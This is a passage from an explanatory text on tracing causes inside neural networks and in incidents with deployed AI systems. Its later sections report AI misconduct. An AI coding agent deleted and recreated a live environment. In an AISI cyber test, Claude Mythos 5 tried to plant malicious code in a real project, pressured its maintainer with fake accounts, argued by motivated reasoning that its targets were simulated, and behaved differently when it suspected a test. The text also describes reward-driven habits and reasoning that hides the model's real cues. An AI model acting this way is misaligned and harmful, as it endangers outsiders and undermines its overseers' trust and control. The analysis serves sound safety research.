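H₂ = f₂(H₁)

Y = f₃(H₂)

X is the input and the only outside variable, H₁ and H₂ are the activations in two layers, and Y is the output. These equations are exact, but for a language model they contain billions of weights, and the variables have no names. People need a much shorter causal model that still predicts what interventions on the network would do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such models.

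### Activation patching

Activation patching copies activations from one run of a network into another. Suppose the bank's scorer were tiny, with only two hidden units. With income in thousands, its equations are:

h₁ = max(0, 30 − income)

h₂ = max(0, 42 − income)

risk = h₁ + h₂

Here 30 is the income the applicant needs to afford the repayments, and 42 is the typical income for her occupation. The scorer returns "high risk" if the total is above 10. An engineer runs the scorer on the misread income, replaces one unit's activation with its value from the run on the correct income, and recomputes everything that depends on that unit.

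| Run | h₁ | h₂ | Risk | Score | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misread income (24) | 6 | 18 | 24 | High | 0 |
| Correct income (42) | 0 | 0 | 0 | Low | 1 |
| Misread income, h₁ patched | 0 | 18 | 18 | High | 0.25 |
| Misread income, h₂ patched | 6 | 0 | 6 | Low | 0.75 |

The last column is a standard measure of how much of the difference between the two runs a patch removes:

recovery = (patched − misread) / (correct − misread)

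Patching h₂ changes the score but patching h₁ does not, so the mismatch with her occupation, unlike the affordability of the repayments, was a but-for cause of the high score.

If the cut-off were 5 instead of 10, neither patch alone would change the score, but patching both would. This is overdetermination again, so an engineer who patches one unit at a time can miss real causes. A bigger difficulty is that we know what h₁ and h₂ mean only because we wrote their equations. Nobody writes the equations of a trained network, and a single unit may respond to several unrelated things.

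### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction tests a complete simple causal model of the network, whereas a patch tests only one place in the network. The model correctly describes the network if an intervention on the model has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. Beckers and Halpern formally defined causal abstraction in 2019.

A common test case is a network that receives four objects and must answer whether the first pair and the second pair are alike in one respect: either both pairs match or neither does. A natural simple model has two steps:

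V₁ = 1 if the first two objects are the same, otherwise 0

V₂ = 1 if the last two objects are the same, otherwise 0

Y = 1 if V₁ = V₂, otherwise 0

To test it, researchers use an interchange intervention, which gives a variable in one run the value it had in another.

| Run | Input | V₁ | V₂ | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | A, A, B, C | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second | D, E, F, F | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| First, with V₁ from the second | A, A, B, C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

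The simple model predicts that the swap changes the answer to 1. The researchers then copy the activations that supposedly hold V₁ from the network's second run into its first run and check whether the network also answers 1. Neither original run gave that answer, so the network cannot match the prediction by repeating an old output. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the network's answer matches the prediction. If 930 swaps out of 1,000 match, the accuracy is 93%, compared with about 50% for guessing.

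The test requires a mapping that specifies which activations hold V₁. The simplest mapping picks out particular units. But a network may spread one variable over many units, so researchers often use a linear mapping, which represents the variable as weighted sums of activations. They train the weights on many swaps so that the network's answers match the simple model's, then measure how often the answers match on swaps they held back.

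### Mappings that do too much

A mapping need not be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that if it can be any reversible function, then any simple model that solves a task can be matched perfectly to almost any network that solves it. They assume that:

- the possible inputs can be listed, even if the list never ends;
- every layer's activations differ for different inputs;
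- each layer has activations that lead to any given output;
- the network has enough layers and units for the simple model's steps;
- the network solves the task.

The reason is roughly that the activations identify the input, so a flexible enough mapping can compute the simple model's answer from them and then set activations that make the network give that answer. The match is perfect because the mapping has done the computation.

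Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that this happens in practice. They trained a small network on the task with two pairs. With linear mappings, accuracy fell sharply in the third layer, which looks like evidence about where the network compares the objects. With non-linear mappings, accuracy was almost perfect in every layer, which removed that evidence. The most complex mapping scored over 80% even on an untrained network with random weights.

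Sutter and colleagues then tested Pythia, a family of language models, on completing sentences such as "Ana and Ben met, and Ben gave a book to". The simple model checks the order of the names and picks the one that is not repeated as the giver. Only the two largest of the four models tested learned the task, yet the researchers could match the simple model to all four. The match was perfect for untrained copies of every size. An untrained network has no procedure for choosing the right name, so we can't learn how it works from a perfect match.

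One reply is to allow only linear mappings. In the largest Pythia model, which began to learn the task at about training step 3,000, the accuracy of linear mappings rose roughly in line with the model's own skill, while the most complex mapping was almost perfect from the start. But linear mappings find only what the network stores linearly, and there is good evidence that networks store some concepts in other ways. Linear mappings also sometimes scored higher than the model itself did on the task. Sutter and colleagues conclude that researchers must decide case by case how to restrict the mappings.

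Another reply is to test the mapping on new inputs. The non-linear mapping failed when the training and test sentences used different names. But new inputs of the same kind are not enough, because the untrained networks also got their high scores on held-out examples. It is also sensible to fit the same kind of mapping to an untrained copy of the network and report both scores.

### Several explanations for one behaviour

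Even a well-restricted search may not give a single answer. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) cites a 2025 result that one circuit can fit several simple models, and vice versa. A circuit is a part of the network that is enough to produce a behaviour.

Sun and Toneva's experiments show that networks can produce the same behaviour through very different procedures. The task is to decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. A network can sort the list and compare it with 1 to 10, or check for duplicates. Sun and Toneva hand-built networks for four sorting procedures and two counting procedures, then made 100 variants of each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so they are hard to tell apart by their answers.

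Sun and Toneva compare two networks without having to describe either. They vary the parts that do not affect the task and check whether each network's variants resemble one another more than they resemble the other network. A score near 1 means the two networks are hard to tell apart. Different sorting procedures scored 0.43 against one another on average, and sorting scored 0.01 against counting. A bank that kept two versions of its scorer could use a test like this to check whether an update had changed the scorer's method as well as its outputs, but the test would not show what either method was.

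Researchers often don't state their assumptions when they prefer one explanation. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, list the assumptions behind the main methods. Researchers who use activation patching, for example, assume that the chosen units include every route by which the cause acts, that the patch does not switch on a route that was inactive in the original run, and that the measured output captures the behaviour of interest. In one study they discuss, patching what seemed to be the right direction in a network's activations produced the expected change, but so did activating a direction at right angles to it, so the successful patch did not show which of the two the network used.

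Lin and Liu audited ten well-known papers and found that none had a section on such assumptions. Eight treated a good test score as fully or partly establishing the causal claim. Lin and Liu chose the papers themselves, so the counts can't be generalized to the whole field. A second audit of 30 papers also found no such sections, but its two readers saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely include one. The readers also agreed on how far a paper disclosed its assumptions for only 57% of the papers. The argument for stating assumptions is sound without these numbers.

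### Better tests of an explanation

Many studies report accuracy as a single number, without a margin of error. For scores between 0 and 1, Asiaee gives a formula for the number of tests needed to come within ε of the true average with probability 1 − δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

A margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence requires 738 swaps, and a margin of 1 point requires 18,445. The formula is valid only if researchers fix the number of swaps in advance, but in practice they often watch the results and stop when the results look good. Asiaee therefore provides wider margins that stay valid no matter how often researchers check the results, and a way to concentrate on suspected failures without biasing the average. A refinement reduces the number of tests by a factor of 10 to 30.

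Asiaee also asks researchers to state which interventions the average covers. Swapping a tenth of a simple model's variables at a time is a much milder test than swapping half of them, so the same explanation can get different scores. In tests on handwritten digits and on the small language model GPT-2, some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support. These guarantees cover only sampling error, so a mapping that does all the computing itself would still get an excellent score with a very narrow margin of error.

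In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested whether more than thirty measures for scoring explanations could tell valid explanations from broken ones. They built ten simulated systems for which the correct explanation is agreed, and made broken versions of each explanation. Measures based on how well an explanation predicts outputs, or on what information the system contains, were unreliable. Only measures based on interventions worked, and only if those interventions also covered the parts of the system that the explanation leaves out.

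The tiny scorer shows why the parts an explanation leaves out matter. Suppose it had a third unit that responded to the applicant's postcode, and someone explained the scorer using only h₁ and h₂. The explanation's predictions would always be right as long as every test swapped only those two units between applicants from the same postcode. Changing the third unit would expose the omission. Interchange intervention accuracy also checks only the final output, so even a perfect score does not establish that the intermediate steps are correct.

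Méloux and colleagues propose a measure that includes the missing check. It passed every test on all ten systems, sometimes with as few as 30 interventions. But they wrote the mapping for each system by hand, while in a neural network researchers usually have to find the mapping.

### Attribution graphs for single outputs

Causal abstraction starts with a simple model that somebody has guessed. An attribution graph starts with the network, and describes how it produced one output from one input. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the method at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. It has five main steps:

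1. *Replace.* The researchers train a second network, a transcoder, to imitate many of the model's units with "features". Only a few features are active at once, and many have a recognisable meaning, such as Texas.
2. *Correct.* For the input being studied, they add error terms so that the replacement's output exactly matches the original's.
3. *Freeze.* They hold the model's attention fixed. Attention determines which earlier words the model draws information from.
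4. *Connect.* They draw an arrow from one feature to another, with a strength equal to the first feature's activation times a fixed weight. An activation of 4 and a weight of 0.5 give a strength of 2.
5. *Prune.* They remove weak nodes and arrows. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and 80% of the explained behaviour.

Even then, hundreds of features and tens of thousands of arrows may remain, so people group similar features by hand.

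Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the method on Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. When they asked the model to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered "Austin". The graph had a path from Dallas to Texas to Austin, and another directly from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step path, they suppressed the Texas features in the original model and activated California features they had found with a question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that a representation of the state affected the answer in this run.

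Lindsey and colleagues report that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even those graphs captured only a small part of what the model did. The method's limitations explain this. Nobody can interpret the error terms, but without them the best replacement for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. And because the method freezes attention, the graphs show what information moved between words but not why the model moved it.

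A graph can also contain the wrong steps. *Cross-Layer Transcoders Are Incentivized to Learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) shows this with a small hand-built network that computes whether exactly one of *a* and *b* is true and exactly one of *c* and *d* is true. Its first layer checks each pair and its second layer combines the results. A transcoder of the type used on Claude 3.5 Haiku reproduced every output perfectly, but its features led straight from the inputs to the final answer, skipping the intermediate step. Training penalises a transcoder for using many features but adds little penalty for extra outputs from a feature already in use, which encourages shortcuts.

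Real language models show signs of the same problem. In Gemma 2, graphs made with this type of transcoder attributed nearly all of the answer to the first two layers, whereas graphs made with a separate transcoder for each layer spread the attribution evenly across layers. This evidence is indirect, because nobody knows the true circuit in Gemma 2. But an investigator who wants to know whether a model worked out an answer or recalled it would need to see the step that this type of transcoder tends to skip.

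Other groups have since reproduced many of the original findings on open models, according to Neuronpedia, a website that hosts tools for this research. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) extends the method to a model that also reads images, but still relies on human experts to derive the final circuit. *DifFRACT* (2026) extends it to image generators and measures how well the graphs predict what happens when someone removes a feature's source from the original model. The median rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.57 to 0.69 for three generators, where 1 would mean the graph ranked every effect correctly. The graphs are therefore useful for choosing which effects to test, but too unreliable to replace testing.

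Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a model's computation can be described using as few of its own neurons as learned features. Tracing circuits directly through the neurons removes the gap between the model and a replacement built from learned features, though someone still has to work out what each neuron means.

### Written reasoning as a causal record

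Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which looks like a ready-made causal record. But a model computes its answer from the question as well as from the written steps, so the graph has two routes:

question → written steps → answer

question → answer

If the second route mostly determines the answer, the steps can be sensible and still have little effect on the answer. To find out, researchers change a step and check whether the answer changes.

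In *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) had models chain together invented facts in two to six steps, so that changing one step implied a particular new answer. When they edited the text of a step, Qwen3-4B gave the implied answer in 88.2% of cases. When they left the text alone and patched the activations at that step, it gave that answer in 76.9% of cases, compared with 11.3% for patches at random positions.

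They conclude that editing text overstates how much the steps matter. But the gap may be partly due to the patch, which changed the activations from one layer upwards and left the original word in place below it. Editing the text is the more direct test of whether the answer would have been different if the model had written something else. In both tests, the steps matter less in a smaller model, Qwen3-1.7B. Patching gave the implied answer in 68% of its two-step problems but only 30% of its six-step ones.

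The results are worse when the model can easily reach an answer without its notes. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) had 12 models fill in a checklist, a query or a record of a program's steps, and then give the result that followed from it. In one task, the items ticked on a rubric determined the grade for a chemistry answer, and the researchers edited the rubric and asked for the grade again. On three of the four tasks, the result matched the notes before the edit but not after it in 18 to 23% of cases.

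The largest model, with 235 billion parameters, gave an answer consistent with its own record of a program's steps 74% of the time, but was consistent both before and after an edit to that record only 16% of the time. It could presumably work out the program's output from the code and ignore the false step. This may help accuracy, but it means that the written steps did not determine the answer.

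Somov and colleagues also tested a remedy in which the model passes its checklist to an ordinary program that computes the result. This removed most of the problem. A bank could likewise have its scorer fill in a checklist and use a few lines of code to turn the ticks into a score. Every tick would then have a known effect on the score, although the reasons for each tick would remain unknown.

Tests of larger commercial models have to work without access to the models' activations. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each written step is necessary for the answer, and whether it is sufficient, in 16 leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus. It also cites a study of 12 open models in which the measured faithfulness of the reasoning depended more on training method than on model size. Faithfulness ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, so a result for one model is weak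 evidence about another.

Researchers also disagree about what should follow the edit. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) corrupts one step and deletes the later ones, while *Project Ariadne* (2026) has the agent rewrite the later steps. When the model rewrites them, it may correct the error, so the final answer can stay the same even though the edited step had an effect. *RFEval* (2026) counts a change in either the reasoning or the answer as an effect, but also requires the reasoning and the answer to be consistent with each other.

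Editing a model's written reasoning cannot reveal a cause that the model never wrote down. Singhal and Kumar, in *Believe it or Not*, trained a small model to use hints hidden in multiple-choice questions while writing plausible reasoning that never mentioned them. It answered 98% of questions correctly with the hints and 38% without, so removing the hints from the questions reveals their influence, while editing the reasoning would not. Lindsey and colleagues found a related case by examining the internal computation of Claude 3.5 Haiku, which started from an answer suggested in the prompt and worked backwards to an intermediate result that would lead to it.

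### Tracing an output to training examples

A network's weights come from its training, so an output also has causes among the training examples. The true counterfactual for one example is what the model would have produced if its developers had trained it without that example. Finding this requires retraining the model, which takes far too much computation to repeat for every example in a large model's data.

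*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), covers several substitutes. OLMoTrace searches the training data for passages that match the output word for word. This is quick and easy to check, but a match doesn't show that the document caused the output, since the model might have written the same words without it. Other methods estimate an example's effect from gradients, which measure how a small change in each weight would affect the output. TracIn adds up these effects over copies of the model saved during training. Datamodels are more direct. Researchers train many models on different parts of the data, then fit a formula that predicts the output from the examples included.

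A gradient estimate of the effect of removing a training example can be wrong even in a simple model. Suppose a lender predicts its loss on a new loan by averaging its losses on three past loans. Those losses were 2, 4 and 12 thousand, so the prediction is 6 thousand. Retraining without the third loan lowers it to (2 + 4)/2 = 3. The usual gradient estimate relies on each example having a small weight in the average, and it gives a fall of only (12 − 6)/3 = 2, to 4. With thousands of past loans, the two methods would give almost the same answer. The effect is harder to estimate in a neural network, because removing an example changes every later step of training, and small changes can add up.

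Researchers measure an estimator's accuracy by retraining a model on many random subsets of the training data and comparing its actual outputs with the estimator's predictions. This is practical for small models, but nobody can retrain the largest models enough times to know how accurate the estimates are. An estimator that is accurate for a small model may not be accurate for a large one.

Two training runs on the same data can produce different models if they start from different random weights, so an investigator who retrains a model to test the effect of an example needs several runs with the example and several without it. If the data contain two copies of an article, they can overdetermine the output, so that removing only one changes nothing. The output's origin may also lie outside the training examples, as when OpenAI traced a habit of its models to a training reward, a case discussed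 in the next section.

### What a partial internal graph adds

In the refused loan, adding the scorer's hidden units to the graph does not change the document reader's degree of responsibility. In the tiny scorer, f(0) = 0, so the misreading has degree 1/2. The hidden unit h₂ also has degree 1/2, because the applicant gets her loan if both h₂ and the fraud rule are set to 0. The unit h₁ has degree 0. Although h₂ counts as a cause, it only transmits the effect of the misread income to the score, so adding it to the graph does not add a responsible party.

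The internal graph adds a reason for the score, which may matter to the people involved. The applicant learns that the bank's software classified her income as implausible for her job, so a payslip would help her more than asking for a smaller loan. A regulator may ask whether the vendor knew that its scorer treated such mismatches as risky, and whether it had a duty to check.

A link that someone has confirmed by intervening in the original network is good evidence even if the rest of the graph is missing, but a link's absence from the graph is weak evidence that the network lacks it, because the method may have pruned it, skipped it or left it in an error term. Lindsey and colleagues similarly say that a safety audit that finds no problem should reassure people only slightly. A vendor therefore cannot use an attribution graph in which gender does not appear to prove that its scorer ignores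 gender.

A confirmed link is also narrow in scope. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of a model that complied with a harmful request. An experiment may show that changing its activations in a certain way would have made it refuse that request, but not that the same change would work on other harmful requests. Like a closed-box rerun, such a result is enough to address one applicant's complaint but not to repair the scorer.

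An internal graph is perhaps most useful for suggesting a test that can be run without looking inside the network. Once h₂ has led the engineer to suspect occupation, she can resubmit the file, keeping the misread income of 24,000 but changing the occupation to one in which that income is typical. The risk falls from 24 to 6 and the score becomes "low risk". An auditor who doubts the label on h₂, or has never seen the weights, can repeat this test on the scorer.

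## How companies and investigators traced faults in deployed systems

Researchers have tried most of the methods so far on benchmarks, simulations and small networks. When a chatbot with millions of users develops a fault, the company that runs it has to look for the cause in its servers and code, the instructions it gives the model, and the model's training. Since 2025, several companies and one government institute have published accounts of such searches.

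### Three bugs behind one complaint

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain that the answers had got worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains that the company could not at first tell these complaints from the usual ones. It opened an investigation at the end of the month and found three overlapping bugs, all in the software around the models:

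- *Routing.* From 5 August, some requests to the model Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. This affected 0.8% of requests until 29 August, when a routine change in how Anthropic spread the load raised the share. It reached 16% in the worst hour.
- *Corrupted output.* A wrong setting, introduced on 25 August, occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense, such as Thai characters in the middle of an English answer.
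- *Token selection.* New code for choosing tokens triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chips. The most probable token sometimes vanished from the choices.

Anthropic's own tests had missed the three bugs, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations the engineers could read. User reports of specific symptoms helped the engineers tell the bugs apart.

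The third bug had two causes. Since December 2024, a workaround for a related problem had happened to hide the compiler bug. Anthropic removed the workaround in August because its engineers thought they had fixed the underlying problem. Let L = 1 if the compiler has the bug and W = 1 if the workaround is in place:

Fault = L and not W

The bug and the removal are each but-for causes, with a degree of responsibility of 1. An engineer who asks only what changed just before the trouble will find the removal and miss the bug. Anthropic's engineers also found the bug, and demonstrated it with a short program that gave correct results on an ordinary processor. The bug had been hard to catch because its behaviour depended on which operations ran before it and on whether debugging tools were switched on.

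Anthropic reversed the faulty changes and corrected the routing. When symptoms stop after such a fix, that is strong evidence about their cause. But Anthropic never reproduced the token-selection bug on Sonnet 4, and reversed that change there as a precaution. Since it fixed the other two bugs at around the same time, better answers from Sonnet 4 would not show that the token-selection bug had ever affected that model.

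The percentages are also little help in explaining any one answer. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server, and anyone whose first request went there was likely to have later requests sent there too. To investigate a bad answer from 31 August, a user would need the routing record for that request, which would show only whether it went to the wrong server. Someone would then have to rerun the request several times on the right server to learn whether the answer would probably have been better. Anthropic accepted that it had fallen short of its own standard and blamed nobody else.

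### Grok's instructions

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated posts on the social network X. xAI said the next day that someone had, without authorisation or the usual review, altered the bot's prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each request. It did not name the person. It began publishing Grok's prompts and promised round-the-clock monitoring.

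In July 2025, Grok praised Hitler in public posts. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update had been active for 16 hours, and xAI said it was independent of the underlying language model. It had made the bot too likely to echo the posts it was replying to, including extremist ones. xAI reported removing parts of the instructions in experiments to find the lines responsible. These included one instruction not to be afraid of offending politically correct people and another to reflect the tone of the post.

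Removing lines and rerunning the bot is the right kind of test, although xAI named the lines without giving the rates of offensive posts with and without them. If we take its result as correct, the lines were a but-for cause. It does not follow that the model played no part. Let I = 1 if the lines are in the prompt and M = 1 if the model tends to answer such lines with praise for Hitler:

Offensive post = I and M

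Changing either the prompt or the model prevents the post. Many people could follow an instruction to be blunt and match the tone of a conversation without praising Hitler, and a differently trained model might have done the same. To show that the model contributed nothing, xAI would have had to give other models the same instructions and get similar posts. The prompt was the part xAI could change within hours, so it was sensible to fix it first, but that doesn't make it the only cause.

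### A user's error or an AI's

Amazon made a similar distinction in a dispute with the *Financial Times* in February 2026. The newspaper reported that an Amazon cloud service had failed for 13 hours in December 2025 after engineers let Kiro, the company's AI coding agent, make changes. The agent had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon replied that this was user error, not AI error, because an engineer had broader permissions than expected. It said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool.

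Amazon's reply and the newspaper's account can both be true. The permissions were a but-for cause if narrower ones would have prevented the deletion, and so was the agent's choice if a more careful one would have prevented it. Amazon and the newspaper disagreed about which of the two departed from what people should be able to expect, which depends on what duties apply. An engineer has a recognised duty not to work with excessive permissions, but nobody has settled what an agent with such permissions owes its users or who must answer for it.

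### Goblins

Engineers cannot fix a fault in a system's learned component by removing a faulty line of code. In November 2025, after OpenAI launched its model GPT-5.1, users complained that it had become oddly overfamiliar in conversation. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to count them. According to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), the use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch and "gremlin" by 52%.

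A rise of 175% means 2.75 times as many mentions, which can still be very few, and OpenAI did not find it alarming at the time. The habit grew with GPT-5.4, and a second analysis found it concentrated among users who had selected a "Nerdy" personality for the chatbot. This personality produced 2.5% of all ChatGPT responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions, so mentions were about 78 times as frequent per response with the personality as without it (66.7/2.5 = 26.7, compared with 33.3/97.5 = 0.34). Only OpenAI has the data to check these percentages. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, for example, repeats them from OpenAI.

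An internet fashion for goblins was an unlikely explanation, because it would have affected all the personalities more evenly. At least two other explanations remained, because Nerdy differed from the rest in both its prompt, which asked for playful language, and its training. The training used reinforcement learning, which gives a model's outputs scores, called rewards, and makes high-scoring outputs more likely. OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets in the audit, the reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style tended to be higher for outputs with the creature words. If the scores favored neither kind of output, one would expect about half.

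This explains the habit under the Nerdy prompt but not elsewhere, since the reward applied only when that prompt was present. OpenAI tracked the creature words through training and found that they rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. If they tripled with it, in other words, they nearly tripled without it. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred, and describes a loop that could have spread it further:

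reward → creature words in outputs → outputs reused as training data → more creature words in later outputs

A search of the data used to fine-tune GPT-5.5 did find many examples with goblins and gremlins, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The transfer is plausible, but OpenAI inferred it from two trends that rose together. A second reward or a batch of data that favoured such words in every style would produce the same pattern. OpenAI could test the transfer directly by training a copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and checking whether goblins still appeared in ordinary conversations, but it reports no such run. Mentions fell when OpenAI withdrew the personality in mid-March 2026, but that shows the effect of no longer using the prompt, not the effect of the reward. OpenAI then both removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data, so if later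 models lose the habit, it will be hard to say which change was responsible.

GPT-5.5 had already started training by then. It never had a Nerdy personality, but its rate of creature words rose again, as expected from the loop. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, never to mention such creatures unless they were clearly relevant. The instruction hides the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that starts Codex without the instruction, so outsiders can compare its output with and without the instruction, but they cannot compare models trained with and without the reward. OpenAI took responsibility for having "unknowingly" rewarded the metaphors.

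### A test that reached real people

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests AI models. According to its *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems on 28 July 2026. The models under test were supposed to solve a cybersecurity exercise in a small artificial network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) states that in nine of 43 runs, its model Claude Mythos 5 took actions that affected real people and organisations outside the exercise. In the worst run, it tried to get malicious code into an unrelated software project and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer. The code was not accepted, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

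Several parts of the system were candidates for the cause:

- AISI had deliberately given the models access to the internet and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking.
- The instructions wrongly told the model that the intended solution was off limits, which made success within the rules very difficult or impossible, as Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reports from Anthropic's account.
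- Nobody had told the models to avoid the internet, according to Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026).
- The model had a tendency to go on looking for a way to finish the task when it should have stopped.

Internet access was certainly a but-for cause, because without it nothing could have reached the project. The mistaken instruction may have been one too. A rerun with the correct instruction would test that, because a model that can solve the exercise has less reason to look elsewhere. The two published analyses focus on another possible cause, which is that Mythos 5 misunderstood its situation. During the run, it had written that the people it was dealing with were simulated. If it attacked them because of that misunderstanding, better information should have stopped it.

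### Replaying the run with different facts

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, carried out AISI's replays. When a run's history grows too long for the model to read at once, software has the model replace it with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and added facts that suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. The model then continued from the edited summary for up to 50 turns, while a second program with no internet access invented the tools' responses. In separate copies, the researchers asked the model directly whether the attack would harm a real person.

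Anthropic replayed the same run from several points. The Anthropic figures below come from Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), an article on a small news site.

| Replay | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the attack | None | Began the attack in 83% of replays |
| Anthropic, before the attack | Model's earlier reasoning notes possible harm to real people | Began it in 13% |
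| Anthropic, during the attack | None | Stopped by itself in 2% |
| Anthropic, during the attack | Transcript shows that the developers are real | Stopped in 5% |
| AISI, just before a key step | 16 facts added | Continued every time |
| AISI, just before a key step | 16 facts and an explicit ban on attacking | Continued in 3 of 25 |

Tian and Pearl's bounds use these rates to estimate the probability of necessity, which is the probability that an outcome in the original run would not have occurred without its suspected cause. For the start of the attack, the suspected cause is that the model did not consider early on that it might harm real people. The attack begins with probability 0.83 without this thought and 0.13 with it, so the probability of necessity is between 0.84 and 1. With the thought, the model would very probably not have begun the attack. For the later stage, the suspected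 cause is that the transcript did not make clear that the developers were real. The model continues with probability 0.98 without the clarification and 0.95 with it, so the probability of necessity is only between 0.03 and 0.05.

Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". That fits the figures, but besides the timing, the early replay changed the model's own reasoning, while the late one changed the facts it was given. A model may well be more likely to act on a concern that appears to be its own than to draw the right conclusion from a fact. An investigator could separate the two explanations by making the same change at both points.

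AISI's result is harder to explain as a misunderstanding. After about four added facts on average, Mythos 5 more often than not said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, yet it kept attacking even with 16 facts. So the statement that the target was simulated looked like the reason for the attack, but was probably not a but-for cause of its continuing. The ban on attacking, by contrast, stopped the attack in 22 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared often attacked in circumstances where, when asked separately, they said that attacking would cause harm.

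Järviniemi and colleagues also examined the arguments models gave for thinking the maintainer was simulated. Mythos 5 argued, for example, that the maintainer must be an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant, though a human who uses such an assistant would have one too. The researchers defined 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every instance they found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, whereas random mistakes should sometimes support the opposite conclusion. They call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the task. They concede that their evidence for this is indirect, because AISI does not have the records of how Anthropic trained the model.

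These replays are awkward because they make the model's mistaken belief true. In July the maintainer was real, but the model wrote that he was simulated. In a replay he is simulated, so a model that notices signs of this and carries on has read its situation correctly, regardless of what is in the edited summary. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of the replays for this reason. They believe the problem does not undermine their main findings about Mythos 5. In a larger set of 100 invented scenarios, Mythos 5 stated in fewer than one in ten runs that its tools' results were made up.

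The behaviour recurred in that larger set of runs. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, Opus 4.8 in 8% and Opus 5.5 in none. Replacing the model is an intervention, and the rates suggest that the model, as well as the test's design, was a cause of what happened. But the newer Claude models also remarked more often that they might be in a test of their alignment, meaning whether they act as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't, so the lower rates may not carry over to real work.

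Both organisations accepted part of the responsibility. The Record quotes AISI as admitting that its own "evaluation design choices and specific configurations" had partly enabled the incident. AISI has stopped allowing internet access in such tests until it has stronger controls. AISI (2026) adds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic called the episode a serious failure of alignment.

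### A diagnosis that Anthropic withdrew

Anthropic had reached a different conclusion about similar incidents three months earlier. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on 30 July 2026, describes tests in which Anthropic's models entered the real systems of three organisations. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error gave them access. Anthropic judged at the time that the incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures, because the models had kept writing that everything around them was simulated.

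In September, Anthropic withdrew that judgement and regretted having made strong claims about what a model believed on the basis of what the model had written. By then it had replayed the runs with altered evidence, and the three models turned out to respond to different things:

- Mythos 5 kept attacking when the evidence of a real target grew stronger, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same tool results one at a time without the rest of the run, were much more likely to recognise a real system.
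- Opus 4.7 had realised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.
- An internal research model had stopped of its own accord on realising that the target was real. In most replays it carried on, so the good outcome may have been luck.

The last case shows the risk of judging a model from a single run. An investigator who read only that log would conclude that the model could be relied on to stop once it understood the facts.

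The configuration error remains a but-for cause of all these incidents, and Anthropic still believes that none would have happened in a properly isolated environment. But Anthropic was wrong to excuse the models on that basis in its July account. When it searched its training records for the origin of the biased reasoning, it found no single root cause. Examples appeared during reinforcement learning but did not become more common as training went on. Adding training exercises on alignment reduced the bias, but this does not show that the lack of such exercises caused it.

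### Faults in written parts and in learned ones

The cases differ a good deal in how long the faults lasted:

| Fault | Kind of part | How long it lasted | What the company changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misrouted Claude requests | Hand-written | 30 days on Anthropic's own service | Routing rules |
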